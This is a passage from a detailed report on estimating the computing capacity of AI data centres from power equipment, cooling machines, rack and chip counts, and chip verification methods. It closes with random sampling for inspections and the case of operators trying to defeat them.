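In early 2026, permit files showed none of the temporary turbines at Southaven. In its *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025), the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality accepted that turbines on trailers were "mobile" if they stayed for less than 12 months, which exempted them from the usual air permit. Reuters got its count of the turbines by requesting the department's emails with xAI's consultants. This is a good method wherever a regulator must release its correspondence, since a company may describe equipment to officials long before telling anyone else about it.

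The exemption may not last. On 30 October 2026 a federal judge rejected xAI's argument that the turbines needed no permits, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). If other courts agree, trailer-mounted turbines like these will start to appear in permit files.

Many of these turbines are also rented. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou report that in 2025 the rental company Solaris had about 400 MW of turbines serving xAI, 240 MW of them at Colossus 1, and that Solaris also leased some from third parties. A rented turbine can be moved to another customer or between the same customer's sites. Anyone adding a count made at Memphis in March to one made at Southaven in August could therefore count the same turbine twice. Dated photographs of the serial numbers would prevent that.

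### Batteries and uninterruptible supplies

The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) is usually in an electrical room near the hall, so only visitors on a tour will see it. A capacity estimate depends on the UPS's rating in kilowatts or kilovolt-amperes. Battery life, commonly 5 to 10 minutes according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, doesn't affect the estimate.

A UPS of this kind normally feeds the IT equipment and not the chillers, so its rating, minus the spares, gives IT power without an estimate of peak PUE. However, operators often install a lot of spare UPS capacity. If a visitor finds four UPS rooms of 10 MW each, they protect 20 MW in a 2N design. In a 4N3R design, three of the four sets can carry the full load, so the same rooms protect 30 MW. Knowing the operator helps a visitor judge which design is in use, because companies that rent out space in smaller data centres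 commonly use 2N, while the largest cloud companies prefer designs like 4N3R.

Some halls have no UPS room. Meta introduced a rack design whose power shelves can hold batteries with a few minutes of backup power, which makes a central UPS unnecessary. A visitor who finds no UPS room should check the racks for batteries before concluding that the hall is small or unfinished.

Larger batteries stand outside in rows of containers. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou spotted Tesla Megapacks near Colossus 2, where the batteries help manage the power from Southaven. A battery's megawatt rating is the most load it can carry, and its megawatt-hour rating determines how long it can carry that load. Batteries don't generate power, so neither rating belongs in the total for the site's supply.

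Batteries, however, can supply some of the backup power that would otherwise come from diesel generators. According to Teslarati's *SpaceX hid behind another name in the Arizona desert* (2026), SpaceX is planning a 6 GW campus with 24 GWh of batteries, enough to run it at full load for four hours, which is longer than many power cuts. A visitor to such a site might find few diesel generators or none, and an estimate based on counting them would be far too low.

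### Diesel generators

Backup generators, which stand in a row beside the building, are the easiest power equipment to count. On large campuses, each one usually produces 2 to 3 MW. They normally have to power the cooling as well as the computers, so their combined capacity should be compared with the power of the whole facility.

The Axios reporter in Virginia counted almost 40 backup generators at one Digital Realty building. She didn't give their ratings, so the estimate here is based on an assumed 2.5 to 3 MW each, with one spare in every five. The last two rows use a peak PUE of 1.4 because Digital Realty isn't one of the companies to which Epoch AI applies its lower figure.

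| 40 generators | 2.5 MW each | 3 MW each |
|---|---|---|
| Total rating | 100 MW | 120 MW |
| Facility power with one in five spare | 80 MW | 96 MW |
| IT power with no spares | 71 MW | 86 MW |
| IT power with one in five spare | 57 MW | 69 MW |

The highest figure for IT power is about one and a half times the lowest. Reading one nameplate would remove a good part of that. If it said 3 MW, and the other units were visibly the same model, the left-hand column would drop out and facility power would be between 96 and 120 MW. (Some plates also give kilovolt-amperes, which is a bigger number and the wrong one to use.)

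An air permit would give a better estimate than a count on the ground. If it listed 38 units of 2.75 MW each, the total would be 104.5 MW, and only the number of spares would be unknown. But a permit describes a plan, so the count is still useful for showing how much of the plan has been built.

The number of generators alone is a poor way to compare buildings. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball found up to 36 at one of Meta's older standard buildings and 34 at one of Google's. Google's building is less than half the size but, by their estimate, has more than three times the power per square foot. If it were exactly half the size with exactly three times the power per square foot, it would have 1.5 times the power of Meta's building with two fewer generators, because each of its generators is larger.

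The biggest problem with estimating capacity from generators is that an operator can choose to protect only part of the load. Epoch AI says that backup capacity often matches a site's peak load but is sometimes much lower, increasingly so at the largest AI data centres. Partial backup makes sense for training, because a run that loses power can restart from its last saved copy, whereas a bank's payment system has to keep running. A very large site with 100 MW of generators could therefore have several hundred megawatts of computing. The generators' total capacity, excluding spares, is safer to use as a lower limit on the facility power planned for the buildings they serve, with the upper limit estimated from the transformers or turbines.

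## Estimating computing capacity from cooling equipment

Cooling equipment limits a data centre's computing capacity, as transformers and turbines do, because the heat from the servers has to be removed. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2*, SemiAnalysis's guide to cooling, that servers give off about one kilowatt of heat for every kilowatt of electricity they use. A hall running 80 MW of computers therefore needs at least 80 MW of cooling, whichever chips are in it. A training cluster may have no backup generators, but it must have cooling, so cooling equipment is often a better guide than generators to the size of an AI site.

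Cooling capacity has to be slightly larger than IT power, because power converters and lights also give off heat. Epoch AI calls the ratio of cooling capacity to IT power the cooling overhead, which lies between 1 and the peak PUE. For the invented building with 80 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.25, an overhead of 1.1 would mean 88 MW of cooling.

### Telling the machines apart

| Equipment | How it works | What it looks like | Capacity of a large unit |
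|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | Refrigerates water and blows the heat into the air | A long box with a grid of small fans on top, on the roof or beside the building | 2 MW, with 18 fans |
| Evaporative cooling tower | Sprays warm water over a porous filling, where some of it evaporates | A tall block with one very large fan on each section, or cell | 7 to 8 MW |
| Dry cooler | Blows air over sealed pipes of warm water, without refrigeration | Usually much like a chiller, but some have very large fans | 2 MW, with more than 20 fans |
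| Air-cooled condenser | Blows air over pipes of hot refrigerant from a compressor elsewhere | Fans above or beside banks of finned pipes | Depends on the design |

Based on capacities from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, mistaking a chiller for a dry cooler has little effect on the estimate, since both remove around 0.1 MW of heat per small fan. Mistaking a dry machine for an evaporative one causes a much larger error, because evaporating water carries away far more heat than warming the same stream of air.

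A visitor on the ground can identify cooling equipment from clues that satellite images lack. An evaporative tower has falling water inside, often gives off a visible plume on a cold day, and typically needs a water treatment plant nearby. A chiller contains compressors, which are usually audible, and its nameplate lists a refrigerant. A dry cooler has only fans and pipes. Backup generators, like cooling units, stand in rows of boxes, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that they lack the fans on top.

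Some cooling towers have their fan at the side or bottom, where it is invisible from above. In *Quantifying the cooling demand of Manhattan using aerial images*, Barth, Menberg and colleagues recognise these towers by the metal grid on top and the pipes around them.

Cooling towers often work with water-cooled chillers, which stand indoors and can handle 15 to 20 MW each. The heat passes through the chiller and then the tower, so adding their capacities would count the same heat twice. If a site has separate cooling systems, such as the cooling towers and air-cooled chillers at xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, the visitor needs to add their capacities.

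### Epoch AI's cooling model

Epoch AI first identifies the type of equipment, because chillers and towers need different formulas. Its analysts then count the units and the fans on each, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor area of the unit. A regression (a formula fitted to makers' specifications for hundreds of products) predicts the capacity of one unit from these measurements. The rest is arithmetic:

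- Cooling capacity = capacity per unit × number of units
- IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

Suppose a visitor counts 50 chillers of 2 MW each outside the example building. Together they can remove 100 MW of heat, enough for 91 MW of IT power at an overhead factor of 1.1. If six are spares, the other 44 are enough for 80 MW.

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to double what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. TechSpot reported that fan speed is one of the main reasons. The errors have been smaller in practice. When Epoch AI compared its predictions with other values, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, they were between 77% and 118% of those values. Epoch AI also suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, which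 for an estimate of 100 MW means between 71 and 140 MW.

I would rely on the factor of 1.4 rather than the narrower range.

The narrower one makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI found larger errors at first and then tuned the model using the same reference data.

Barth and colleagues tested a similar method on equipment of known capacity, predicting chiller capacity from the number of fans and cooling tower capacity from floor area. For 36 chillers at a German research campus, they overestimated total capacity by 7.7%, with an average deviation of 18.5%. For 596 cooling towers in Manhattan, they overestimated the total by 23%, with an average deviation of 48%, and they generally overestimated the capacity of towers above 16 MW. Estimates based on chillers are therefore more trustworthy than those based on cooling towers.

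The totals were more accurate than the individual predictions because many of the errors cancelled out across Manhattan, where the machines differ from roof to roof. A data centre often has dozens of identical units, so if the formula is 40% too high for one, it is 40% too high for all of them. A visitor can reduce this error by reading a single nameplate, but not by counting more units at the same site.

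### Google's Omaha building

Epoch AI's example of a successful check is a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan.

Epoch AI compared the model's estimate with a permit document that gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry rule of thumb, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat. The permitted flow therefore corresponds to 48,160 tons, or 212 MW, which appears to be within 1% of the model's estimate.

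The permit figure covers two buildings. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from Nebraska's environment department, lists 14 towers in Buildings 1 and 2, with a total of 28 cells that each have a flow of 5,160 gallons per minute. The seven towers of one building have half the total flow, 72,240 gallons per minute, which converts to 106 MW. On this evidence, the model's figure was about twice as high as it should have been.

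The rule of thumb could be wrong for this site because it is based on towers that cool the water by 5.6 °C. If these towers cooled it by 10 °C, the same flow would carry 191 MW of heat, which is close to the model's figure. A permit that lists only the flow isn't enough to determine the temperature drop.

Other evidence favours the lower figure. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a group of Google data centres where 28 cells serve about 200 MW of IT power, or 7 MW per cell. The backup generators also suggest a lower figure. NDEE lists the fuel consumption of Building 1's 41 large generators. If they turned 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, they would produce about 120 MW, which would be too little for a building that needed 210 MW of cooling, unless Google chose to back up only part of it.

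Epoch AI seems to have revised its view. Its *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, cites a draft permit document with details of the towers and puts each building at 79 MW of IT power. Epoch AI may have reached this figure by treating one of the seven towers as a spare, which would leave 91 MW of cooling, and dividing by an overhead of 1.15, but this is only a guess. With the same overhead, the original 210.5 MW would have supported 183 MW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates Building 1's capacity at 40,000 H100-equivalents, and 183 MW would have raised that to about 93,000.

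The mix-up also weakens the evidence that the model is accurate. Epoch AI reports near-perfect estimates in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, and Omaha is probably one of them.

### What closer access adds

A visitor who can walk up to the equipment should start with the model numbers on the nameplates. The maker's data sheet for each model gives its capacity under stated conditions, which makes the regression unnecessary. A ton of refrigeration, used for chillers, is 3.517 kW, but a cooling tower ton is 4.396 kW because the tower must also remove the compressor's heat. Using the chiller's ton for a tower would make the estimate 20% too low.

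The host can also explain which units are spares. As with transformers, an idle unit isn't necessarily a spare, and many fans stop in cool weather.

With access to the pipes, the visitor can measure the heat directly:

Heat removed = water flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Water's specific heat is about 4.19 kilojoules per kilogram per degree Celsius. If 1,000 kg of water passes through the halls every second and returns 10 °C warmer, it carries away 1,000 × 4.19 × 10 = 41,900 kilowatts, or about 42 MW. The control room normally displays the flow and both temperatures. A visitor who doesn't want to rely on the host's instruments can clamp an ultrasonic flow meter onto the pipe and attach two thermometers.

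Small thermometer errors matter when the temperature rise is small. If the two thermometers are each wrong by 0.3 °C in opposite directions, the result is off by 6% for a rise of 10 °C and 12% for a rise of 5 °C. Antifreeze lowers the coolant's specific heat, often by several per cent.

The amount of heat a visitor measures depends on which pipe they choose. Water between the halls and the chillers carries only heat from the building. Water between the chillers and the towers also carries heat from the compressors, which adds about 14% for the efficient chillers that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe. Some servers may not be on the water loop. Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin* states that over 90% of the company's Fairwater data centre uses a closed liquid loop and the rest uses outside air, so a measurement on the loop there could miss up to a tenth of the heat.

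All these measurements give the heat output at one moment. A reading of 42 MW at a building with 88 MW of cooling could mean that half the racks are missing or that half the chips are idle.

Water consumption offers a rough check at sites with evaporative towers. Google's Nebraska data centres consumed about 732 million gallons in 2025, according to Flatwater Free Press' *Data centers can guzzle serious water* (2026). Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 megajoules, so if all the water evaporated, it removed an average of 210 MW of heat over the year. The towers also lose some heat directly to cold air, so the actual average was probably higher. This figure is a yearly average for several sites combined, and a water bill for one site would be more informative.

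### Sites where counting fans goes wrong

Estimates based on cooling equipment depend heavily on identifying the equipment correctly. Epoch AI mistakenly estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin when it applied the formula for evaporative towers to air-cooled machines. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* put the site at 369 MW of IT power in July 2026, about a quarter as much, and doesn't list the cooling model among its methods for that figure.

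The mistake is easy to understand. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* describes 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across, which is even larger than the tower fans in Omaha. Dividing 1.5 GW among them gives 8.7 MW per fan, a reasonable figure for an evaporative tower, while dividing 369 MW gives only 2.1 MW.

Epoch AI calls the machines condensers, while Lockwood, who keeps notes on large computing systems, calls them closed-loop dry coolers. Both names refer to equipment that doesn't evaporate water. Microsoft's announcement that it filled the loop once, during construction, strongly suggested this before anyone measured the fans.

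Even the right type of machine may serve only part of a site. SynMax (2026), a company that monitors industrial sites, flew a drone over Fairwater in August and reported that the large array cools one of two halls, while the other hall has cooling units along its sides. Counting only the big fans would have missed the second hall's cooling. Following the pipes from each group of machines to the building it serves can help avoid this error.

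The model can still be useful at sites like this once the type is clear. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* combines it with drone images and other evidence to estimate the IT power of Microsoft's sister site near Atlanta at 636 MW.

Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans to count, and Epoch AI's model excludes them. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found no outdoor cooling units at an Amazon campus in Manassas, Virginia, where the largest building has 50 MW of IT power. They believe that outside air enters through slatted openings called louvres and leaves through exhaust fans on the roof. Many Microsoft and Meta buildings work in a similar way.

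A visitor could measure the louvres instead. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give a rule of thumb of 165 to 170 cubic feet of air per minute for each kilowatt of heat. A 50 MW building would then need about 4,000 cubic metres of air per second. If the air enters at 2.5 metres per second, the louvres must have about 1,600 square metres of open area, roughly the area of six tennis courts. This method is very rough because the capacity estimated from a given louvre area is proportional to the assumed air speed. It is still better than assuming that a building without chillers has no significant computing capacity.

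An estimate based only on chillers would also fail at Envision's Galaxy campus, which has no central chiller plant. It would be close to zero, even though the campus has 120 MW delivered. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* explains that liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers there share one water loop instead. The heat still has to leave that loop, so a visitor needs to find and measure the equipment that removes it.

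A data centre's owner isn't a reliable guide to its cooling system either. Google relies heavily on evaporative towers, but ITPro's *Google talks up new Texas data center that uses minimal water* reports that the company is building an air-cooled site in Wilbarger County.

### Climate, design margin and missing chips

The same cooling machine removes different amounts of heat in different climates. The 2 MW rating of the 18-fan chiller applies when the outside air is at 35 °C, and its capacity falls as the air gets hotter. Evaporative towers also lose capacity as humidity rises, so they work better in Arizona than in Singapore. In a cold place such as Inner Mongolia, an operator can often cool water with outside air alone, and a given number of fans may support more computing than in Texas. An analyst should therefore use the data sheet's capacity at the temperature of the hottest days on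 which the site has to run at full load.

Operators can save energy by installing more fans than they need and running them slowly. A fan's power use varies with the cube of its speed, so running it 10% slower saves 27% of the energy. An estimate that assumes full speed would be too high for a well-designed site that does this. Counting spare units would also make the estimate too high.

Cooling equipment also arrives before the chips. In Omaha, Epoch AI saw three towers at Building 2 in July 2024 but doesn't count the building as operational until November. Permits can show planned cooling equipment even earlier. The Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Westwood Solutions LLC*, a public notice from July 2026, proposes to allow 24 more two-cell towers at the Omaha site. At the flow and temperature drop assumed for the existing towers, the new ones could remove another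 360 MW of heat.

Even a perfect estimate of cooling capacity would not show which chips a building contains. From the outside, the first three Omaha buildings have similar cooling, and Epoch AI estimates that each has 79 MW of IT power. But it puts their computing capacity at about 40,000, 48,000 and 111,000 H100-equivalents, because it assumes that the later buildings contain newer Google chips.

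## Identifying and counting the hardware inside the server hall

At Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, a building under construction can reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assumes that these will be Ascend 950DT chips, based on when the building should open, and that they will fill about 76% of the space. The 76% is the reported rack occupancy of the surrounding district, and Epoch AI applies it to the campus's other buildings too. A visitor who got into the finished hall could check both assumptions.

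### Counting from the hall down to the chip

The count is a multiplication:

Chips = halls × rows per hall × compute racks per row × servers per rack × chips per server

A compute rack is a rack whose servers contain AI chips. If the rows differ in length or contents, the visitor has to walk every row and count its compute racks, instead of counting those in one row and multiplying by the number of rows.

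The best published example comes from Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis. In 2024 the company let Patrick Kennedy of the hardware website ServeTheHome film inside. *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* (Kennedy, 2024) describes servers with eight H100 chips each, eight servers to a rack, and racks in groups of eight. It also gives a round figure of 25,000 chips for each of four halls.

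| Level | Number | Chips so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per server | 8 | 8 |
| Servers per rack | 8 | 64 |
| Compute racks per group | 8 | 512 |
| Groups per hall | About 49 | About 25,000 |
| Halls | 4 | About 100,000 |

The figure of 49 groups per hall is calculated from 25,000 chips, and Kennedy doesn't report counting groups or racks. His visit is therefore good evidence for the layout of a rack but much weaker evidence for the total number of chips. A visitor could have tested the total by walking through one hall and checking for about 49 groups, or 391 compute racks.

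Tom's Hardware's *First in-depth look at Elon Musk's 100,000 GPU AI cluster*, which covers the same tour, reports a total of over 1,500 GPU racks, or close to 200 groups. At 64 chips per rack, 1,500 racks would hold 96,000 chips, and 200 groups would hold 102,400. Both figures fit the claim of 100,000 chips, but someone could easily have calculated the rack and group counts from that claim.

Supermicro, which supplied the servers, sponsored Kennedy's article on the tour, and xAI had to approve it. Kennedy blurred some of the footage and was deliberately vague in places. He couldn't open a server because all of them were running training jobs, so he used pictures of a prototype from a trade show the year before. The count went out of date quickly because xAI was already expanding the site when he visited.

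### Racks, servers and chips that are easy to miscount

At Colossus 1, each compute rack has a pump unit at the bottom that circulates the coolant. According to Tom's Hardware, the unit is as tall as one of the servers above it. A visitor who mistook it for a ninth server would count 72 chips per rack and 112,500 for the site. The error would be hard to notice afterwards, because Nvidia's newer racks do have 72 chips.

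Other racks contain no AI chips. They hold network switches, storage, or servers with only CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in any computer. Kennedy noticed that some storage servers at Colossus 1 looked very similar to the CPU servers. Both are thin, while the AI servers are four times as tall and have coolant hoses with red and blue fittings. Water pipes at the back of a Colossus 1 rack are a poor clue to whether it holds AI chips, because the rear doors contain radiators that also cool the storage, CPU and network equipment.

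A host's figure for "racks" may include some that hold no AI servers. Supermicro, for example, sells a package of 32 eight-GPU servers in five racks. At eight servers per rack, the servers would fill only four, and the fifth presumably holds the network equipment. If a host had 500 racks in this arrangement, only 400 would hold AI servers, and a visitor who multiplied 500 by 64 chips per rack would overestimate the number of chips by 25%.

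The same problem arises inside an NVL72, Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. A data sheet from Supermicro (2025) shows nine switches in the middle of the stack of compute trays. A visitor who counted them as compute trays would get 108 GPUs instead of 72.

If the host won't open a server, a visitor can use the network cables to check how many GPUs are inside. Each AI server at Colossus 1 has nine fast network links, one for each GPU and one for the CPUs, so a visitor could count those links and subtract one. This only works if the visitor already knows how the operator designed the network.

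Visitors and hosts can also mean different things by "chip". Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two dies, which are separate pieces of silicon in one package. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical paper about Huawei's AI system, describes the same equipment as 160 chips and as 320 dies. Nvidia sells a "superchip" that combines two GPUs with a CPU, so the 72 GPUs in an NVL72 are in 36 superchips. It is safest to record the word the host used and ask how many packages are in one server.

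A rack can be partly empty. Blank panels can cover the unused positions, and from the end of a row a half-filled rack looks much like a full one. Visitors should therefore count the servers in each rack, or at least in a good number of racks, before using one per-rack figure for the whole hall.

### Two halls with 160 racks each

Knowing a rack's design matters even more than counting racks accurately. Two halls might each have 160 racks, one with Nvidia's NVL72 and the other with CloudMatrix384, Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910C chips.

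The first hall has 160 × 72 = 11,520 chips. In the second, each system takes up 16 racks. Twelve are compute racks, and *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on software for the system, reports that each holds four servers with eight chips apiece. The other four contain only switches that connect the servers. The hall has room for ten complete systems, or 3,840 chips.

Both counts include the switches that join the chips into one system. Nvidia puts these inside the NVL72, while Huawei puts them in separate racks. Neither count includes storage or the wider network, so a real hall would need more racks. If the visitor mistook Huawei's 40 switch racks for compute racks, they would calculate 160 × 32 = 5,120 chips, which is a third too many. But 5,120 would be correct if the host's figure of 160 already excluded the switch racks.

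To compare performance, the visitor has to convert both counts into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases these on each chip's peak "dense" 8-bit performance. Chip makers often quote a higher "sparse" figure, which assumes the chip can skip part of the work because many of the numbers are zero.

NVIDIA lists 720 petaflops of 8-bit performance for an NVL72 rack with GB200 chips, which is almost certainly the sparse figure. For 4-bit operations it lists 1,440 and 720 petaflops, which *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a set of online notes, labels sparse and dense. The chip performs 8-bit operations at half the 4-bit speed, so 720 petaflops in 8-bit corresponds to the sparse 1,440. The dense 8-bit figure would be 360 petaflops per rack, or 5 per chip.

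The CloudMatrix384 paper doesn't state the Ascend chip's peak 8-bit performance, but one of its tests implies about 1.5 petaflops. Each chip processed 5,655 tokens (pieces of words) per second, which the paper says is 3.76 per teraflop, and 5,655 divided by 3.76 is 1,504 teraflops. *Ascend to Science* (2026) supports this estimate with a figure of 378.9 teraflops per die in 16-bit. The chip's two dies would then reach 758 teraflops in 16-bit, and 1,516 in 8-bit if that is twice as fast.

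| | NVL72 | CloudMatrix384 |
|---|---|---|
| Racks counted | 160 | 160 |
| Racks with AI chips | 160 | 120 |
| AI chips | 11,520 | 3,840 |
| Peak dense 8-bit performance per chip | 5 petaflops | 1.5 petaflops |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 2.5 | 0.76 |
| H100-equivalents in the hall | 29,100 | 2,900 |

The Nvidia hall has three times as many chips but ten times the peak performance. An analyst who used Nvidia's sparse figure by mistake would think the gap was twentyfold.

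Estimates for Nvidia's GB300, the successor to the GB200, can also go wrong if they use the wrong 8-bit format. The two common formats are FP8, for floating-point numbers, and INT8, for whole numbers. Nvidia lists a GB300 rack at 720 petaflops in FP8 but only 24 in INT8, so reading the INT8 row of the data sheet instead of the FP8 row would make the estimate 30 times too low.

The figure of 2,900 H100-equivalents is based on peak performance, so it shouldn't be read as a prediction of how fast the hall would do a particular job. In the test above, Ascend chips processed 90% as many tokens per second as the H100s in a comparable test, although their peak performance is only 76% as high. This comparison comes from a paper presenting Huawei's own system, so it may well favour Huawei, and the result could be different for another kind of work.

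These figures also apply only to these two designs. *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, an investor newsletter from Convequity, describes a Huawei cluster due in late 2026 with over 520,000 Ascend 950DT chips in more than 10,000 racks. At that density, 160 racks would hold about 8,000 chips, more than twice as many as in the CloudMatrix hall. But each chip would have only about 1 petaflop of 8-bit performance, so the hall would be equivalent to roughly 4,000 H100s.

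Other sources support the surprising result that a newer Huawei chip can be slower than an older one. Epoch AI's estimate for the unfinished building at Horinger works out at about half an H100 per chip. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* notes that, by Huawei's own plans, its 2026 chip would be less powerful than its best existing one. A visitor therefore shouldn't assume that a new Huawei rack contains faster chips.

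### How to establish which chip is inside

A visitor can identify chips in several ways, from looking at the rack to having the chip authenticate itself. The more reliable checks need more cooperation from the operator.

| Check | What it can establish | What the operator may object to |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the rack | The general design, and often a short list of possible chips | Visitors seeing the layout of the hall and network |
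| Model label | What the maker says it built | Photographs, which could reveal suppliers |
| Serial number matched to the maker's records | Which model the maker shipped under that number, and to whom | Disclosing purchases and suppliers |
| Opening a server | How many chips are present, and sometimes their markings | Downtime, damage and exposure of the design |
| Signed response from the chip | That a chip with a particular secret key answered | Running outside software or connecting outside equipment |

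**Appearance.** The wide boxes at Colossus 1 and the thin trays of an NVL72 are easy to tell apart, but chips within the same family often aren't. Supermicro sells the same eight-GPU server with H100 chips or with H200 chips, which have more memory. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 both come in racks of 72. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, they have the same 8-bit performance, so confusing them wouldn't change a count of H100-equivalents. It would affect an estimate of memory or power, since each GB300 chip can draw up to 1,400 watts.

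The company name on a rack isn't much help in identifying the chips inside either. Lenovo sells its own version of the GB300 rack (Lenovo, 2026), as does Supermicro, and both contain Nvidia's chips.

A visitor can identify the exact chip from a label only if it gives the full model name. "H100" covers more than one product. *AscendFHE* (2026) lists a version for standard PCIe slots at 1,513 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about 76% of the 1,979 trillion that defines an H100-equivalent. "Ascend 910" covers a wider range. The CloudMatrix384 paper uses that name for the two-die chip, but *Ascend to Science* lists an older 910A with 256 teraflops in 16-bit, about a third as much as the two dies together. A visitor who writes down only "Ascend 910" could therefore misjudge the chip's computing capacity by a factor of about three.

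A label also describes the server as it left the factory. The operator may have replaced or removed the chips since then, and anyone who wants to deceive a visitor can print a new label.

Checking serial numbers against the maker's records makes a false label much harder to sustain. If someone copies a real serial number onto a second server, an inspector who sees both servers will find the same number twice. If someone invents a number, it won't be in the maker's records. The records can also show that a server was sold to someone other than its current holder, though it may have been transferred legally.

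The serial number on the outside of a server identifies only the server. The chips inside have their own serial numbers, which the operator can usually display on a screen. Reading them this way is quicker than opening the server, but the operator controls the software and could make it show a false list. The method also depends on the chip maker keeping good records and being willing to share them.

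Some servers are fairly easy to open. Kennedy describes hoses at Colossus 1 that disconnect by hand and trays that slide out while the rest of the server stays in the rack. Metal cooling plates still cover the chips once the tray is open. An inspector can count the plates but may not be able to read the markings on the chips without removing the plates, which operators will be very reluctant to allow.

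The inspector also needs a diagram of the server to identify the AI chips. A Huawei server in CloudMatrix384 contains eight AI chips, four CPUs and seven switch chips, so counting all the large chips would give too high a number.

An inspector can verify a chip's identity using a private key, a secret number stored inside the chip. The inspector sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with the private key, and the inspector checks the signature against a public key from the maker. Because the message is new each time, the operator can't replay an old signature.

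This is the strongest of the five checks, but it depends on the key staying secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that someone who extracts a chip's key could fake the chip's location. The extracted key would also let another machine impersonate the chip. The operator could also pass the message to a real chip in another building. To rule this out, the inspector would have to disconnect the server from the network or measure how quickly it answers. Many chips already in use may not have suitable keys.

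For most purposes, combining methods makes sense. A researcher who wants a rough estimate can rely on the rack design and a few model labels, but an official checking export paperwork needs serial numbers.

### What operators stand to lose

Operators sometimes have good reasons to object to an inspection. An inspector who walks through the hall can learn how the company connects its chips, which may be a trade secret, and a device plugged into a server could copy data or damage the system. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) expects companies to worry about spies and saboteurs even if the inspection method protects their data, because inspectors and their equipment would be close to sensitive machines. He notes that states accepted a similar risk at nuclear sites.

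Shutting down one rack can halt work on many others, because the thousands of chips in a large training run work on the same task and regularly wait for one another's results. Shutting down a rack of 64 chips for an hour loses 64 chip-hours if the run can continue without it, but 100,000 chip-hours if a whole run on 100,000 chips has to stop.

Some of these problems have practical solutions. The operator's own staff can handle the equipment while the inspector watches, and the inspector can open servers that are already off for repairs. Servers under repair aren't a random sample, so opening them shows what a typical server looks like but provides little evidence about the rest of the hall. The operator can also turn off or cover the screens along the route.

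Baker's rough calculations suggest that the direct costs of inspecting AI data centres, including interruptions, would be similar to or lower than those states accepted to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. His estimate assumes that the rules cover only AI development that needs a lot of computing. The cost would be higher if inspectors also had to visit many small sites.

### How many racks to inspect

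Walking past 1,500 racks at ten seconds each takes a little over four hours, so a visitor could count every rack at a site like Colossus 1 in a day. Checking the contents of every rack would take far longer, so an inspector can instead check a random sample and work out how likely that sample is to reveal a problem.

Suppose the operator gives the inspector a list of what each of its 1,500 racks contains. A rack is discrepant if its contents don't match the list, and 75 racks, or 5%, are discrepant. The chance that the inspector's first choice is a correct rack is 1,425 in 1,500. If it is, 1,424 of the remaining 1,499 are correct, and so on:

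Chance of finding no discrepant rack = 1,425/1,500 × 1,424/1,499 × 1,423/1,498 × …

There is one fraction for each rack inspected. After 58 racks the product is about 0.048, so the inspector has a 95% chance of having found at least one discrepant rack. The same calculation gives the sample needed when fewer racks are discrepant:

| Discrepant racks out of 1,500 | Share | Racks to inspect for a 95% chance of finding one |
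|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 58 |
| 15 | 1% | About 270 |
| 1 | 0.07% | 1,425 |

A small sample is likely to reveal a widespread problem but can easily miss a rare one. An export-control official may care a lot about 15 racks even if they are only 1% of the site, because at 64 chips per rack they hold 960 chips. The number of racks to check depends little on the size of the site if the share of discrepant racks stays the same. If 5% of 15,000 racks were discrepant, the inspector would need to check 59.

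If 5% or more of the site's racks were discrepant, the inspector would very probably find at least one in a sample of 58. The sample would miss a discrepancy rate of 1% more than half the time, so finding all 58 racks correct doesn't prove that the whole site is.

At eight servers per rack, reading every server's serial number means reading 464 numbers for a sample of 58 racks and 2,160 for a sample of 270. At a minute each, that takes about 8 hours for the smaller sample and 36 for the larger. Checking one server per rack would be enough if the operator only ever replaced whole racks, but an operator who knew that the inspector checked only the top server could leave that one in place and replace the others.

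Detection also depends on how many racks the operator takes the chips from. If the operator takes 960 chips from 15 racks, only those 15 racks will show a discrepancy. If it takes one chip from each of 960 racks, 64% of the racks will show one, and an inspector who checks every chip in just three racks has a 95% chance of finding a discrepancy. A visitor who only counts servers from the aisle would not notice these single missing chips.

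### When the sampling assumptions fail

The figures of 58 and 270 assume that the inspector chooses the racks at random, nothing moves during the visit, and the check never misses a discrepancy. An operator with something to hide would try to make at least one of these assumptions false.

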